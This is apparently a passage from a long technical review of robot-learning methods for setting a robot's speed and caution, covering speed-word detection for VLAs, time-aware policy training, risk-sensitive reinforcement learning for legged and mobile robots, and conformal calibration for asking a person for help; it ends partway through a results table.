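The simplest request would be an ordinary word such as "quickly", but most VLAs don't reliably act on words about how to do a task. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave five VLAs corrections, such as to move further left or lower the gripper, after failed attempts in simulation. The arm followed the stated direction in 53.5% of the episodes they could score, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They suggest this is because each training episode usually has one instruction that names the task and never changes while the robot works. When they retrained the models with descriptions of each stretch of movement, the figure rose to 84.4%, although the models didn't consistently complete more tasks.

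That study tested directions, but the same problem occurs with speed words. Lee and colleagues gave π0.5 instructions containing "quickly" and "slowly". Among successful runs, the arm moved faster for "quickly" than for "slowly" only 52.6% of the time. TempoBridge, which they published in October 2026, avoids this problem by using its separate word detector.

To build the detector, Lee and colleagues put "quickly" in front of 30 task instructions and averaged π0.5's internal signals for that word, then did the same for "slowly". When a new instruction arrives, the program compares each of its words with these two averages. A word that is similar enough to one of them counts as a request for fast or slow movement. If no word qualifies, the robot works at its normal pace.

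The program then multiplies the hand's predicted changes of position by 1.3 for fast, 1.0 for normal or 0.7 for slow. In simulation, it leaves rotations and gripper commands unchanged. An instruction can contain two tempos, as in "quickly pick up the object, then slowly place it on the target". A second small network then uses the camera images and the arm's position to estimate when the first part has ended, and can switch once, from the first tempo to the second. Lee and colleagues trained this network on 40 existing demonstrations with the switching points marked.

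In tests on the 40 LIBERO tasks, with 800 runs for each method, TempoBridge moved the arm faster for "quickly" than for "slowly" in 89.7% of the comparisons between successful runs, up from 52.6% for π0.5 alone. Overall task success was 92.9%, compared with 93.6% for π0.5, but on the longest tasks it fell from 91.5% to 87.0%. The multipliers of 1.3 for "quickly" and 0.7 for "slowly" imply a speed ratio of 1.86, but the median ratio was 1.58.

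The real-robot test used an xArm6 arm and three tasks: putting a mug on a coaster, an apple in a basket and a block in a box. Each instruction asked the robot to do one half of the task quickly and the other half slowly. Lee and colleagues analysed 120 runs, half with TempoBridge and half with π0.5 alone. For each method, every task had 10 runs with "quickly" first and 10 with "slowly" first. With TempoBridge, the median speed was higher in the "quickly" half for all three tasks, whether that half came first or second. With π0.5 alone, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

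The speed measurements cover only the 120 successful runs, not what the arm did when it failed. The success rates were similar. TempoBridge took 67 attempts to reach 60 successes, and π0.5 took 66. The test supports the claim that a word can change the speed of a real arm, but only for two words and fairly simple tasks.

### What a number, a label and a word leave open

A numerical speed request is the easiest kind to check, because a tester can compare the commanded speed with the realised speed. Its main weakness is that 1× means the pace of the people who recorded the demonstrations, which Jing and colleagues point out varies between recordings and even within one. If a demonstrator hesitated before a grasp, a request for 1.5× is a request to hesitate for a third less time. Jing and colleagues suggest evening out the pace of the recordings before defining 1×. Even then, a bystander could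 not tell from the number how fast the arm will pass by in metres per second.

An episode length is an absolute request, so it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a normal pace, but it does depend on the robot because Ai and colleagues count steps instead of seconds. A length of 2,000 steps is 40 seconds on their robots that run at 50 steps a second, but 100 seconds on the heavier arms that run at 20. The user also needs to know how long the task usually takes. The length applies to the whole episode rather than any particular part, so a robot could meet the same target by moving faster throughout or by making fewer mistakes. A quality of 5 is also open to interpretation, since it reflects what the people who scored the recordings considered good.

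Users need no technical knowledge to request a speed in words, but the designer has to decide how much each word changes the speed. TempoBridge always applies a multiplier of 1.3 for "quickly", whether the user wanted a slight increase or double speed. The detector was good at recognising words that describe speed directly, even when it hadn't been built from them. It recognised "rapidly" and "swiftly" 98.3% of the time and "at a slower pace" 95.0% of the time. It treated "carefully" as a request for slow movement only 57.9% of the time, partly because the request itself is ambiguous. A person who says "carefully" may want a gentler grip or more distance from other objects, and TempoBridge can't change either.

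A missed word can also produce the opposite of what the user wanted. Suppose someone tells the robot to quickly pick up a bowl and then carefully place it on a shelf. If the detector recognises "quickly" but misses "carefully", it finds only one tempo, and TempoBridge applies that tempo to the whole task. The arm then places the bowl with its movements multiplied by 1.3.

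## How can one setting change the robot's strategy and not only its pace?

A setting can change a robot's strategy if training rewards different behaviour at different values of the setting. For example, a policy trained with a time ratio can throw a cube into a box when time is short and set it down gently when there is more time. By contrast, Lee and colleagues multiply a finished policy's movements by 1.3 or 0.7, which only makes the arm do the same things faster or slower.

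Yinsen Jia and Boyuan Chen of Duke University developed this approach, which they call time-aware policy learning. They first described it in November 2025 in *Time-Aware Policy Learning for Adaptive and Punctual Robot Control*, which they revised in March 2026 and renamed *Time as a Control Dimension in Robot Learning*.

The behaviour at low time ratios is "cautious" in the sense that the robot moves objects gently, not that it keeps away from people. The policy's inputs describe the objects, the arm and the time, and nothing in its reward concerns people.

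### Three training stages

For each task, Jia and Chen train a policy in simulation in three stages:

1. **Find the fastest way to do the task.** They first train an ordinary policy, with rewards for partial progress and a large reward for success. They then continue training with a reward for success alone, multiplied by the time left before the cutoff. Leaving aside the usual discount for later rewards, a run that ends with six seconds to spare earns twice as much as one that ends with three. From the fast policy's runs they record the average completion time, t_min, and an upper bound on how fast the objects moved, p_max.
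2. **Add the time inputs.** They copy the fast policy into a network that has two more inputs, the remaining time and the time ratio. The copy learns to make the same movements as the original at ratios from 0.2 to 1, and training continues until it performs at most 5% worse. The ratio isn't yet meant to change anything.
3. **Teach the policy to use the time.** Each simulated run has a random ratio between 0.2 and 1, which stays the same until the run ends. Training now rewards the policy for finishing on schedule and limits how fast it may move the objects.

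The fast policy needs its own training stage because a policy that has to learn a long task and learn to do it quickly at the same time may learn neither. The ordinary policy has little reason to hurry, because with a typical discount factor of 0.995, finishing one step earlier makes the final reward only half a percent larger. Rewards for partial progress can even encourage delay. *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning* (Jia and Chen, 2026) describes how a robot can collect such rewards by lingering in a position where the task is almost done. The paper's newer method needs no separate stage for speed because it uses the fastest success so far as the target for later attempts.

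The networks are tiny compared with a VLA, with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Jia and Chen train them on 16,384 simulated robots at once.

### The internal clock

The remaining time T starts at t_min, and the time ratio r sets how fast it runs down over each real time step Δt:

T ← T − r · Δt

If the ratio r stays the same, T reaches zero after t_min / r seconds, which is when the task should be finished. For example, if the minimum time is 4 seconds and the user sets the ratio to 0.5, the task should take 8 seconds. If the user raises the ratio to 1 after 4 seconds, T will have fallen from 4 to 2 by then. The remaining 2 seconds pass at the normal rate, so the task should end after 6 seconds in total.

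A user can also start from a deadline. Finishing the same task in 10 seconds requires a ratio of 4/10, or 0.4. The lowest trained ratio, 0.2, gives the longest schedule, five times the minimum time. On the real robot, Jia and Chen estimate the minimum time by finding the five simulated arrangements most similar to the real one and averaging how long the successful runs took. A ratio of 1 therefore sets a slightly different time when the objects are further apart.

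The policy needs both inputs because two seconds on the internal clock equal two real seconds at a ratio of 1 but ten at a ratio of 0.2.

Changing the rate of the clock also keeps the remaining-time input similar to its values in training. The input counts down from t_min towards zero at every ratio and doesn't jump when the user presses a key. If it were measured in real seconds, it would drop from 4 to 2 in the example above as soon as the user raised the ratio.

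### Rewarding punctuality

When a run ends, training computes a punctuality penalty from the time left on the clock:

c_time = | T_end / r |

Dividing the clock's time by the ratio converts it to real seconds. In the 8-second example, a robot that finishes after 7 seconds has 0.5 seconds left on the clock, so it is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 second early. It would receive the same penalty for being one second late.

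A successful run earns a fixed reward minus this penalty, with a minimum of zero. A failed run earns zero, so a badly timed success never scores worse than a failure. The published settings are a success reward of 1,000 and a timing penalty scale of 100. If the penalty is measured in seconds, each second of error removes a tenth of the full reward.

A robot that only has to be on time could wait for most of the schedule and then rush, so Jia and Chen also limit how fast the objects move.

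### The limit on moving objects

They define instability, p, as the sum of the speeds of all movable objects, leaving out the robot itself. The limit is p_max multiplied by the time ratio, and any excess counts as a cost:

c_inst = max(p − p_max · r, 0)

In an invented example, p_max is 0.8 metres per second and the robot moves a single cube at 0.6. At a ratio of 1, the cube is under the limit, so the cost is zero. At 0.5, the limit is 0.4, so the cost is 0.2. At 0.2, the limit is only 0.16 metres per second.

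The schedule and this limit together explain why the robot's strategy changes. At a ratio of 1, the robot has no time to place a cube carefully, and the limit is high enough to allow a throw. At a low ratio, a throw would exceed the limit and finish too early, so training favours another method, such as lowering the cube into place.

Jia and Chen treat the limit as a constraint instead of subtracting the cost from the reward. Training adds up the costs over a run, counting later ones less, and penalizes the policy only if the total exceeds a threshold. During training, separate networks called critics estimate future rewards and costs. The simulator gives the critics exact information about the objects' motion, which the policy never receives.

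As a result, nothing measures or enforces the limit on the real arm. The policy has only learned to move in ways that tended to stay within it in simulation.

The limit also counts how fast an object travels but not how fast it tips or spins, and it ignores an arm sweeping through empty space. Jia and Chen call the measure coarse and suggest adding acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) or force. A separate rule for hard contact doesn't depend on the ratio. A run fails if the force on the table, or on the cabinet in the drawer task, goes above 20 newtons.

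### Different movements from the same position

To see how the time inputs affect the policy, Jia and Chen took two moments from a cube-stacking run, the grasp and the stacking, and varied only the remaining time or the ratio.

During the grasp, a low ratio produced a movement against the arm's direction of travel, which slowed the arm for a stable grip. A high ratio produced a forward movement that slid the cube towards its target. Multiplying one of these movements by 1.3 or 0.7 could not produce the other, because they point in different directions. During stacking, more time led to slower movement and careful alignment, while less time led to something like a throw.

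The time available also changed how strongly each input affected the policy's output. When time was short, the output depended mostly on the cube's horizontal position and the gripper's position. With more time, the cube's height, the distance between the cubes and the time inputs also mattered. These measurements cover only two moments from one task, so they can't show how general the pattern is, but they do show that the setting changes what the arm does.

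### How much faster is the robot at a ratio of 1?

On a real Franka arm, the time-aware policy took 18% to 48% less time than the ordinary policy. The table gives average times for 10 successful runs of each policy on each task.

| Task | Ordinary policy | Time-aware policy, ratio 1 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cube in a box | 6.24 s | 3.25 s | 48% |
| Pouring into a box | 6.34 s | 4.21 s | 34% |
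| Opening a drawer | 8.53 s | 7.03 s | 18% |

The arm saved time by combining steps. The ordinary policy approached the cube, grasped it, lifted it, lined it up and let go. The time-aware policy slid the cube while grasping it, lifted it on the way to the box and released it in a throw-like motion. When pouring, it swung the cup on the way to the box so the flow started earlier. In the drawer task, it began pulling while the gripper was still closing. No reward specifically targeted any of these skills.

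The averages include only successful runs, so they don't show how often the faster movements failed. Jia and Chen also tested the policies in simulation on 2,000 random arrangements for each task and ratio. At a ratio of 1, the time-aware policy took 25% less time and still succeeded in more than 99% of runs. Across all ratios, it finished within 0.6 seconds of its schedule on average.

The comparison shows the benefit of training for speed more than that of having a setting. Training had never strongly pushed the ordinary policy to finish quickly, and the fast policy from the first training stage, which has no time ratio, might have been just as quick as the one with the setting. Jia and Chen don't report its times on the real arm.

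### How much gentler is it at a ratio of 0.5?

The benefit of the setting itself is clearer at lower ratios. Jia and Chen made the real tasks harder and gave the time-aware policy twice the minimum time. The arm had to stack the cube on another cube whose friction and material differed from those in the simulation. It poured 40 beans into a small cup after training with a single grain, and it opened a drawer loaded with an extra 2 kg.

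Each policy ran 10 times on each task, and the loudest noise was measured as a fraction of the maximum the equipment could record.

| Task | Success, ordinary policy | Success, time-aware policy | Peak noise, ordinary policy | Peak noise, time-aware policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Pouring 40 beans | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Opening a heavier drawer | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

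The differences in stacking and pouring are much too large to be due to chance. The difference in drawer opening could be due to chance with so few runs, although the drop in noise suggests the arm did pull more gently.

The time-aware policy lined the cubes up carefully, poured the beans steadily, and gently shook out the last ones. It gripped the drawer handle firmly and gradually pulled harder. The ordinary policy pulled so fast that the arm's joints lagged further and further behind their commands, which made the low-level controller unstable.

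Jia and Chen overstate these results when they describe the method as 90% quieter and 8 times more robust when moved from simulation to a real robot. The noise fell by more than 90% in stacking and drawer opening but by only 27% in pouring. The true drop in pouring may have been larger, because the ordinary policy's noise was at the top of the recording range. The 8-times figure seems to come from stacking alone, where successes rose from one to nine. Over all three tasks, successes rose from 7 to 27 out of 30 runs, a little under four times as many.

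In the stacking task, the time-aware policy may have been gentler without taking longer. It takes 3.25 seconds to put a cube in a box, and doubling that gives 6.5 seconds, close to the ordinary policy's 6.24. If stacking takes about as long as putting a cube in a box, both policies had roughly the same amount of time but used it differently.

### Would slowing down the ordinary policy have been enough?

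Jia and Chen tested this in simulation with joint interpolation, which, as described earlier, splits each movement into three parts. This slows the arm and also makes it less responsive, because the policy can't react until the arm has finished all three parts.

The simulated cubes were bouncier in this test. The ordinary policy stacked them in 15% of runs at its normal speed and 31% with interpolation. The time-aware policy succeeded in 99% at a ratio of 0.5. In the other three tests, which used 40 beans, a stiffer drawer and a heavier drawer, the time-aware policy succeeded in 73% to 84% of runs, compared with 3% to 19% for interpolation.

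Slower movement therefore explains only a small part of the improvement. The best ratio also varied by task.

### What each part of the training contributes

Jia and Chen also trained versions of the policy without parts of the method. They compared how long the object moved, which they call active time, and how unstable the scene became.

Without the punctuality reward and the instability limit, the robot did not follow the schedule, often stood idle and had high instability. Adding only the punctuality reward increased active time and reduced instability somewhat. With both, active time rose by 62.2%, peak instability fell and the robot still finished on schedule.

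A measure of time alone doesn't define what the robot should do with extra seconds. In *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning*, Jia and Chen train policies to finish quickly and note that slower, safer, smoother or more stable behaviour would need measures other than time.

In another test, Jia and Chen replaced the constraint with an ordinary penalty subtracted from the reward. They tried five strengths, training the robot three times with each. A strong penalty made the robot avoid touching the objects or stopped it from learning, while a weak one had too little effect. Cube stacking needed a strong penalty, but the same strength ruined training for pouring. The constraint worked on all three tasks without this tuning.

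### Meeting a deadline after a disturbance

The remaining time also lets the robot work to another machine's schedule. Jia and Chen had the arm hand a box to a small vehicle that arrived after 5 to 10 seconds, depending on the run. The time-aware policy delivered the box in all 10 runs, and its timing was off by 0.43 seconds on average. The policy also sent its remaining time to the vehicle, which could then adjust its speed.

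The ordinary policy succeeded in 2 of 10 runs. It had no input for a deadline, so it could only be on time by luck.

In a second test, which is more informative about recovery, the researchers fixed the deadline at 7.5 seconds and pushed the box as the gripper approached. The time-aware policy grasped the box again, sped up and succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, with an average timing error of 0.45 seconds. The ordinary policy failed every time and often got stuck.

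This recovery also shows that the time ratio sets a schedule and a degree of gentleness, not a speed limit. If a push delays the robot by two seconds, the clock keeps running, and the policy may then move the arm faster than before even though the user has left the ratio at 0.5. The arm's speed at any moment depends on how far behind schedule it is.

### Setting the ratio for each stage of a task

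A fixed ratio slows the whole task, including parts where gentleness hardly matters. Jia and Chen therefore wrote a rule that divides the task into stages and marks each one as efficient, such as approaching a cube, or stable, such as grasping it. The rule gives stable stages a low ratio and efficient stages a high one, while keeping the total time the same.

The user chooses the total time and the share of it that each stage gets. The mean ratio m is the minimum time divided by the total time. The rule then has three steps:

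1. It divides the stable stages' share of the time by the efficient stages' share and calls the result k.
2. It computes how far the stable ratio can fall: D = min(m − 0.2, (1 − m) / k). This keeps the stable ratio at or above 0.2 and the efficient ratio at or below 1.
3. It sets the stable ratio to m − D and the efficient ratio to m + k · D.

Suppose the mean ratio is 0.5 and the stable stages take 60% of the time. Then k = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The stable ratio can fall by 0.3 before it reaches 0.2, and by 0.33 before the efficient ratio reaches 1, so D is the smaller limit, 0.3. The stable stages then run at 0.2 and the efficient ones at 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.95.

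With a minimum time of 4 seconds, the whole task takes 8 seconds. The stable stages last 4.8 seconds and use 0.96 seconds of the internal clock. The efficient stages last 3.2 seconds and use 3.04 seconds of the clock, so the clock runs out exactly when the task ends.

For cube stacking, Jia and Chen gave 35% of the time to grasping, 35% to stacking and 15% each to approaching and carrying. At a mean ratio of 0.5, the rule gives a ratio of about 0.29 for the stable stages, grasping and stacking, and 1 for the other two. In pouring and drawer opening, the stable stages get half the time, so their ratio is 0.2 and the ratio for the other stages is 0.8.

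In simulation, this reduced instability during the stable stages of all three tasks, compared with using a constant ratio over the same total time. In cube stacking, the benefit grew with the distance the arm had to cover, because a longer schedule left more time for the delicate stages. The researchers found instability too hard to measure on the real arm, so they only filmed examples.

The policy worked despite these changes of ratio, even though the ratio had never changed during a training run. The rule is less flexible because it moves to the next stage when the allotted time is up, whether or not the robot has finished. If a grasp takes longer than planned, the ratio can jump to its high value while the gripper is still closing.

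### Changing the ratio by hand

A person watching the robot can change the ratio as needed. In Jia and Chen's published code, each press of the up or down arrow key changes it by 0.1. The example command for live control of the real arm starts at 0.2, the gentlest trained setting, so reaching 1 takes eight key presses.

In the pouring trial described earlier, the user raised the ratio because they could see that beans had stuck in the cup. The policy could not detect this directly, because its inputs included the positions of the two cups but not those of the beans. During training, only the critics received the beans' positions.

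The drawer trial involved a different problem, an initial pull that was too hard for the arm's joints. According to Tech Briefs' *How Time-Aware Control Makes Robots Faster, Gentler, and Smarter*, a transcript of the researchers' video, the user let the arm approach the handle quickly, had it start the pull gently, and then gradually raised the ratio until the drawer was open. Starting gently kept the joints from falling behind their commands, and speeding up afterward saved time.

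These trials are examples, and Jia and Chen give no success rates for them. They also don't compare the user's adjustments with a well-chosen fixed ratio, which might have worked just as well for the beans. They leave larger studies of how operators understand and use the ratio to future work, so it is still unknown how often an untrained user would notice the problem in time and press the right key.

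## How can caution be set separately from speed?

Caution can be set separately from speed if the policy has a risk parameter, an input that controls how much weight bad outcomes receive. Changing this parameter leaves the schedule and the commanded speed alone. It affects whether the policy chooses a movement that usually goes very well but sometimes ends in a fall, or one that reliably goes fairly well. The time ratio doesn't separate caution from speed, because Jia and Chen's limit on moving objects gets stricter only as the schedule gets longer.

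### Learning the whole spread of outcomes

An ordinary critic predicts only an average reward, so two movements with the same average look equally good, even if one of them sometimes ends in disaster. In distributional reinforcement learning, the approach behind ANYmal's risk parameter, the critic predicts a list of equally likely total rewards, from worst to best. Training with a risk parameter then works as follows:

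1. Each simulated run gets a random value of the risk parameter, which the policy receives as an input.
2. The critic predicts the list of possible totals for the robot's current situation.
3. The program takes a weighted average of the list, and the risk parameter sets the weights.
4. Training makes a movement more likely if it leads to a higher weighted average than expected.

The robot doesn't need the critic after training.

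A common way to set the weights is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and at α = 0.25 it is the average of the worst quarter.

Suppose a robot can use two gaits. Gait A scores 10 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, while gait B always scores 8. At α = 0.5, only the worst half of runs count. For 100 runs of gait A, that half contains 10 zeros and 40 tens, which average 8, the same as gait B. For any α above 0.1, the value of gait A is 10 − 1/α.

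| α | Value of gait A | Value of gait B | Preferred gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | A |
| 0.75 | 8.67 | 8 | A |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| 0.25 | 6 | 8 | B |
| 0.1 | 0 | 8 | B |

As a user lowers α from 1 to 0.51, the robot keeps using gait A, but at 0.49 gait B becomes the better choice. Moving the slider smoothly can therefore change the robot's behaviour abruptly. A trained network may make the switch less abrupt, since its output tends to change gradually with its inputs, but a mixture of two gaits isn't necessarily a good gait.

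Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, found that a simulated boat's success rate fell abruptly when its caution was raised past a certain point. The boat crosses water with six obstacles and four vortices that its sensors can't detect. A network predicts the spread of outcomes for each possible action, and a program picks the action with the highest CVaR, where a lower α means more caution. With their training method, the boat reached its goal in 96% of runs at α = 1 and 95% at α = 0.5, but only 9% at α = 0.25. Most of the other runs at α = 0.25 counted as collisions, a category that includes leaving the area.

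Zhang and colleagues suggest that α = 0.25 fails because it discards three quarters of the predicted outcomes. The boat may also have had too little practice at that setting, because their training gradually moves towards ordinary averages.

### Early risk settings for four-legged robots

Two groups brought this idea to walking robots in 2023. Shi, Bai and colleagues trained a policy for the Aliengo robot on the worst half of outcomes (*Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*). They defined the risks by hand, as penalties for tilting too far or exceeding limits on joint speed, acceleration or torque. Whenever the robot crosses a limit, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving a large penalty, which hardly changes the average reward but strongly affects the worst outcomes.

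In simulation, this policy landed safely from a 40 cm platform in 93% of runs, compared with 14% for an ordinary policy. The user had no setting to adjust. A program could switch between a cautious and a neutral policy based on the spread of the critic's predictions.

An operator or a route planner can set ANYmal's risk parameter. Schneider and colleagues based it on the Wang metric, which gives every outcome some weight but shifts weight towards the bad or the good ones. The bad outcome of gait A in the example above would have a weight of 10% at the neutral setting, 59% at the most cautious and 0.3% at the most risk-seeking. The researchers also trained a version with CVaR, which did worse, possibly because CVaR ignores part of the spread.

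A simulated robot was steered along a course with steep stairs, a 55 cm barrier and an 85 cm drop. At the cautious end of the setting's range, the robot was slow and got down the stairs safely every time, but it would not climb the barrier or step into the drop. At the risk-seeking end, it usually got over the barrier, but it usually fell on the stairs and often crashed in the drop. An operator who wanted the shortest route would have to change the setting along the way.

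Besides the 41 cm step described earlier, they tested the real robot on a 27 cm step, with eight tries at each setting.

| Setting | No attempt | Failed attempt | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The cautious setting led to four failed attempts, compared with three at the risk-seeking setting. Eight tries are too few to rank the settings, but the cautious end may not always mean fewer failures.

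A simpler way to build such a setting is to vary the reward weights, for example by rewarding the robot less for keeping to its commanded speed. Schneider and colleagues tried this in simulation and got lower total rewards. At the most cautious value, where the reward for keeping to the commanded speed was zero, the robot learned to stop walking.

### A family of policies and a program that chooses

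Zeng and Dixit published a method in October 2025 that maximizes a policy's average reward while trying to keep the average of the worst fraction α of rewards above a threshold. The threshold rises as the policy improves. Because training still maximizes the overall average, the policy also learns from its successes. They trained a separate policy for each of five values of α, from 0.05 to 0.75, plus an ordinary policy.

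All training took place on flat ground. They then tested the policies in eight simulated settings that differed from it:

- **Small α did best** with drifting speed readings, motor commands that arrived 0.05 seconds late, rough terrain and sudden pushes.
- **α = 0.25 did best** with changes in friction and with out-of-date sensor readings.
- **The ordinary policy did best** with changes in motor stiffness and on a 20-degree slope, which were the two settings closest to training.

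Zeng and Dixit say their method nearly doubles average and worst-case performance in unfamiliar environments. Their detailed results show a gain that large in only two of the eight settings (drifting readings and late commands). More generally, no single level of caution was best everywhere.

The selection program mentioned earlier therefore tries each policy briefly, then keeps running the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. This estimate is the average reward so far plus an allowance that is larger for policies with few trials or erratic results. The program chose among three policies on a real Unitree Go2 robot. The table compares its choices with each policy's success rate in separate tests.

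| Surface | Success, α = 0.05 | Success, α = 0.25 | Success, ordinary policy | Program's choice after about two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 100% | 100% | 100% | Ordinary |
| Ramp | 55% | 70% | 30% | α = 0.25 |
| Turf with hidden cones | 85% | 60% | 55% | α = 0.25 or ordinary, about equally often |

Each policy had 15 runs on each surface, so most of these differences could be chance. On the ramp, the most cautious policy often failed simply because it didn't reach the top.

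The program settled on one policy within two minutes on flat ground and on the ramp, but not on the turf. There it ruled out α = 0.05, the policy that stayed on its feet most often and would have better suited an operator who cared mainly about falls. The program compares policies by the reward used in training, and this cautious policy earned less reward per second. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their program doesn't favour a safer policy with a lower reward.

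### A risk setting for a mobile arm

Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, added a risk parameter to a simulated Toyota robot with a depth camera and an arm on a wheeled base. They tested the robot on picking up a cube near the limit of its reach. Cautious settings improved the average of the worst 20% of runs. Risk-seeking settings made the robot grasp sooner, which raised the average reward but sometimes led to poor grasps.

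The effect weakened at both ends of the trained range, so the slider's last setting was not the most cautious one. Groom and colleagues also trained a version using CVaR, with α ranging from 0.01 to 1, and its performance collapsed when α fell below 0.05. They suspect the estimates become too noisy. Their critic predicts 200 possible totals, so training at α = 0.01 relies on only two of them.

### Asking for a success rate instead

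A user may find it easier to choose a success rate than a value of α. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot arm that asks for help as often as necessary to meet the user's chosen rate, which was 85% in the paper's tests.

The arm puts a cup in one of two bins, or a block in one of two holes. Its policy proposes ten movements, and a second network predicts what the cameras would see after each one. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, describes these outcomes and estimates how likely each is to be what the user wanted, with "none of these" as an extra option.

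Such models are often overconfident, so Yuan and colleagues don't take the probabilities at face value. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past errors:

1. They collect 80 example requests, and a person marks the correct options each time the model has to choose, which is two or three times per task.
2. For each example, they find the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option and subtract it from 1. This is the error score.
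3. They sort the 80 scores and call the 69th smallest q. The position is 0.85 × 81, rounded up.
4. For a new request, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If a single movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user which one they want. If only "none of these" remains, it asks a person to take over and correct the movement.

Suppose q is 0.8, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. If the left bin has 0.55, the right bin 0.40 and "none of these" 0.05, the robot keeps both bins and asks which one the user means.

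The guarantee assumes that the new request is the same kind of request as the 80 examples. The new request's error score is then equally likely to take any of the 81 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls in the first 69 is 69/81, or 85.2%. In those cases the robot has kept every correct option. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then keeps more options and asks more questions. A robot that asked every time would also meet the target, so the number of questions matters as much as the success rate.

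A user could change the target at run time without retraining, because only the position in the ranking changes. For 95%, the threshold would be the 77th score. A very high target needs more examples. A guarantee of at most 1% failures needs at least 99, by the formula in *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026). With only 80 examples, the robot would have to keep every option and always ask.

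In the cup task, the arm completed 85% of clear requests and 65% of ambiguous ones. In another 25% of the ambiguous cases, it correctly asked a person to step in, which counts as a success under the guarantee. After further training on people's corrections, it completed 85% of all requests. Results on the block task and a simulated task fell slightly short of the target, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of predicting precise contact. Their proof assumes the descriptions of the outcomes are accurate.

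An earlier system, KnowNo (2023), applied a similar rule to written plans. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the robot acts if one option remains and asks for help if several do. Yuan and colleagues point out that KnowNo assumed the robot could carry out whichever plan it chose.

### When the guarantee lapses

The main condition is exchangeability, which means that the new case could have come from the same source as the calibration examples. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured what happens when this condition fails. They gave a VLA several wordings of the same instruction and compared the resulting movements. When the movements disagreed strongly, their program raised a warning and made the robot look again sooner. They set the threshold for a warning so that false alarms should occur at most 10% of the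 time.

On a different group of tasks, 39% of the checks exceeded this threshold, compared with 15.6% when the threshold came from the same group. That 15.6% rose to 33.3% once the program acted on the warnings, because it looked again sooner when disagreement was high and so made more checks at those moments. A speed setting could break a guarantee in a similar way. It changes what the robot observes, so the guarantee from a threshold set at normal speed would not carry over to double speed.

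The guarantee is also an average over many possible sets of calibration examples. With 80 examples, the true rate for a particular set typically lies within about four percentage points of the target. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) warns that a method that controls risk on average can fail in a given deployment if results vary widely, and proposes a stricter guarantee.

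A user also needs to know what counts as a failure. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) describes a method that uses 100 calibration robots to limit how often a damaged robot selects a route it can't complete. The limit applies to route selection, not to the chance of falling, and the method isn't guaranteed to detect a robot unlike the 100.

### Could a caution slider carry a guarantee?

A related method, conformal risk control, could in principle translate a user's stated risk limit into a slider position. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) explains that the method chooses the least cautious setting that keeps the average loss on calibration examples below this limit, after correcting for the finite number of examples. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) extends the method to settings that change which actions the policy itself chooses.

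The basic method requires that losses never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. The risk parameters described above don't always meet this condition, as the boat's collisions at α = 0.25 show. In such cases, *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* replaces each robot's measured losses with an upper envelope, a curve that stays at or above them and never rises with caution. For the boat, this would make every setting look at least as bad as α = 0.25, so the designer would first have to remove that setting from the slider.

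### What the number covers and what it means

A risk parameter can make a robot cautious only about bad outcomes that the reward penalizes and that occur in training. Shi and colleagues list pitch, roll, joint speed, joint acceleration and joint torque. Lowering α in a system like theirs would make the robot more careful about those five, but not about a child in its path or a fragile load on its back.

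The critic's predictions also reflect only the randomness that occurred in training. Groom and colleagues note that their method treats all uncertainty as this kind of randomness and has no separate mechanism for caution in unfamiliar situations. A policy can therefore act boldly even at its most cautious setting when it meets a danger unlike anything in its training.

The number also has no unit that a user can interpret. A value of α = 0.25 refers to the worst quarter of outcomes, but those outcomes are measured in reward points, and the designer chose how many points to deduct for each event. Shi and colleagues' reward deducts 150 points for too much torque in a joint and 100 for rolling more than 57 degrees. The direction of the scale varies too. A lower α means more caution, but in Schneider and colleagues' formula a higher value does, and the table of their real-robot results uses the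 opposite signs.

Other measures are easier to understand. Participants in the user study *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) read a robot's prediction that it would succeed "3/5 times" at putting a can in a basket. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) sets a target for people working near a robot of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

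A developer could find the failure rate for each setting of a risk parameter only by counting failures at that setting, and the rate might differ in other conditions. For example, at α = 0.05, Zeng and Dixit's robot succeeded in 85% of runs on turf and 55% on a ramp.

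## What happens when a user goes beyond the tested range?

A policy turns any speed or caution setting into movements, even one that nobody has tested. Some policies still work far beyond the values they trained on, while others fail in most runs even at values that training covered. The outcome depends on the policy, the robot's motors and the task.

### From a quarter of normal speed to four times

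Jing and colleagues trained one TempoVLA policy at nine speeds from 0.25× to 4× and tested it on the 40 simulated LIBERO tasks. The last column of the table shows how far the hand's movement in one step differed from the movement the policy commanded.

| Commanded speed | Success | Realised speed | Gap between requested and actual movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 75.8% | 0.28× | 0.9 cm |
| 0.5× | 92.8% | 0.53× | 1.9 cm |
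| 1× | 96.6% | 1.00× | 3.8 cm |
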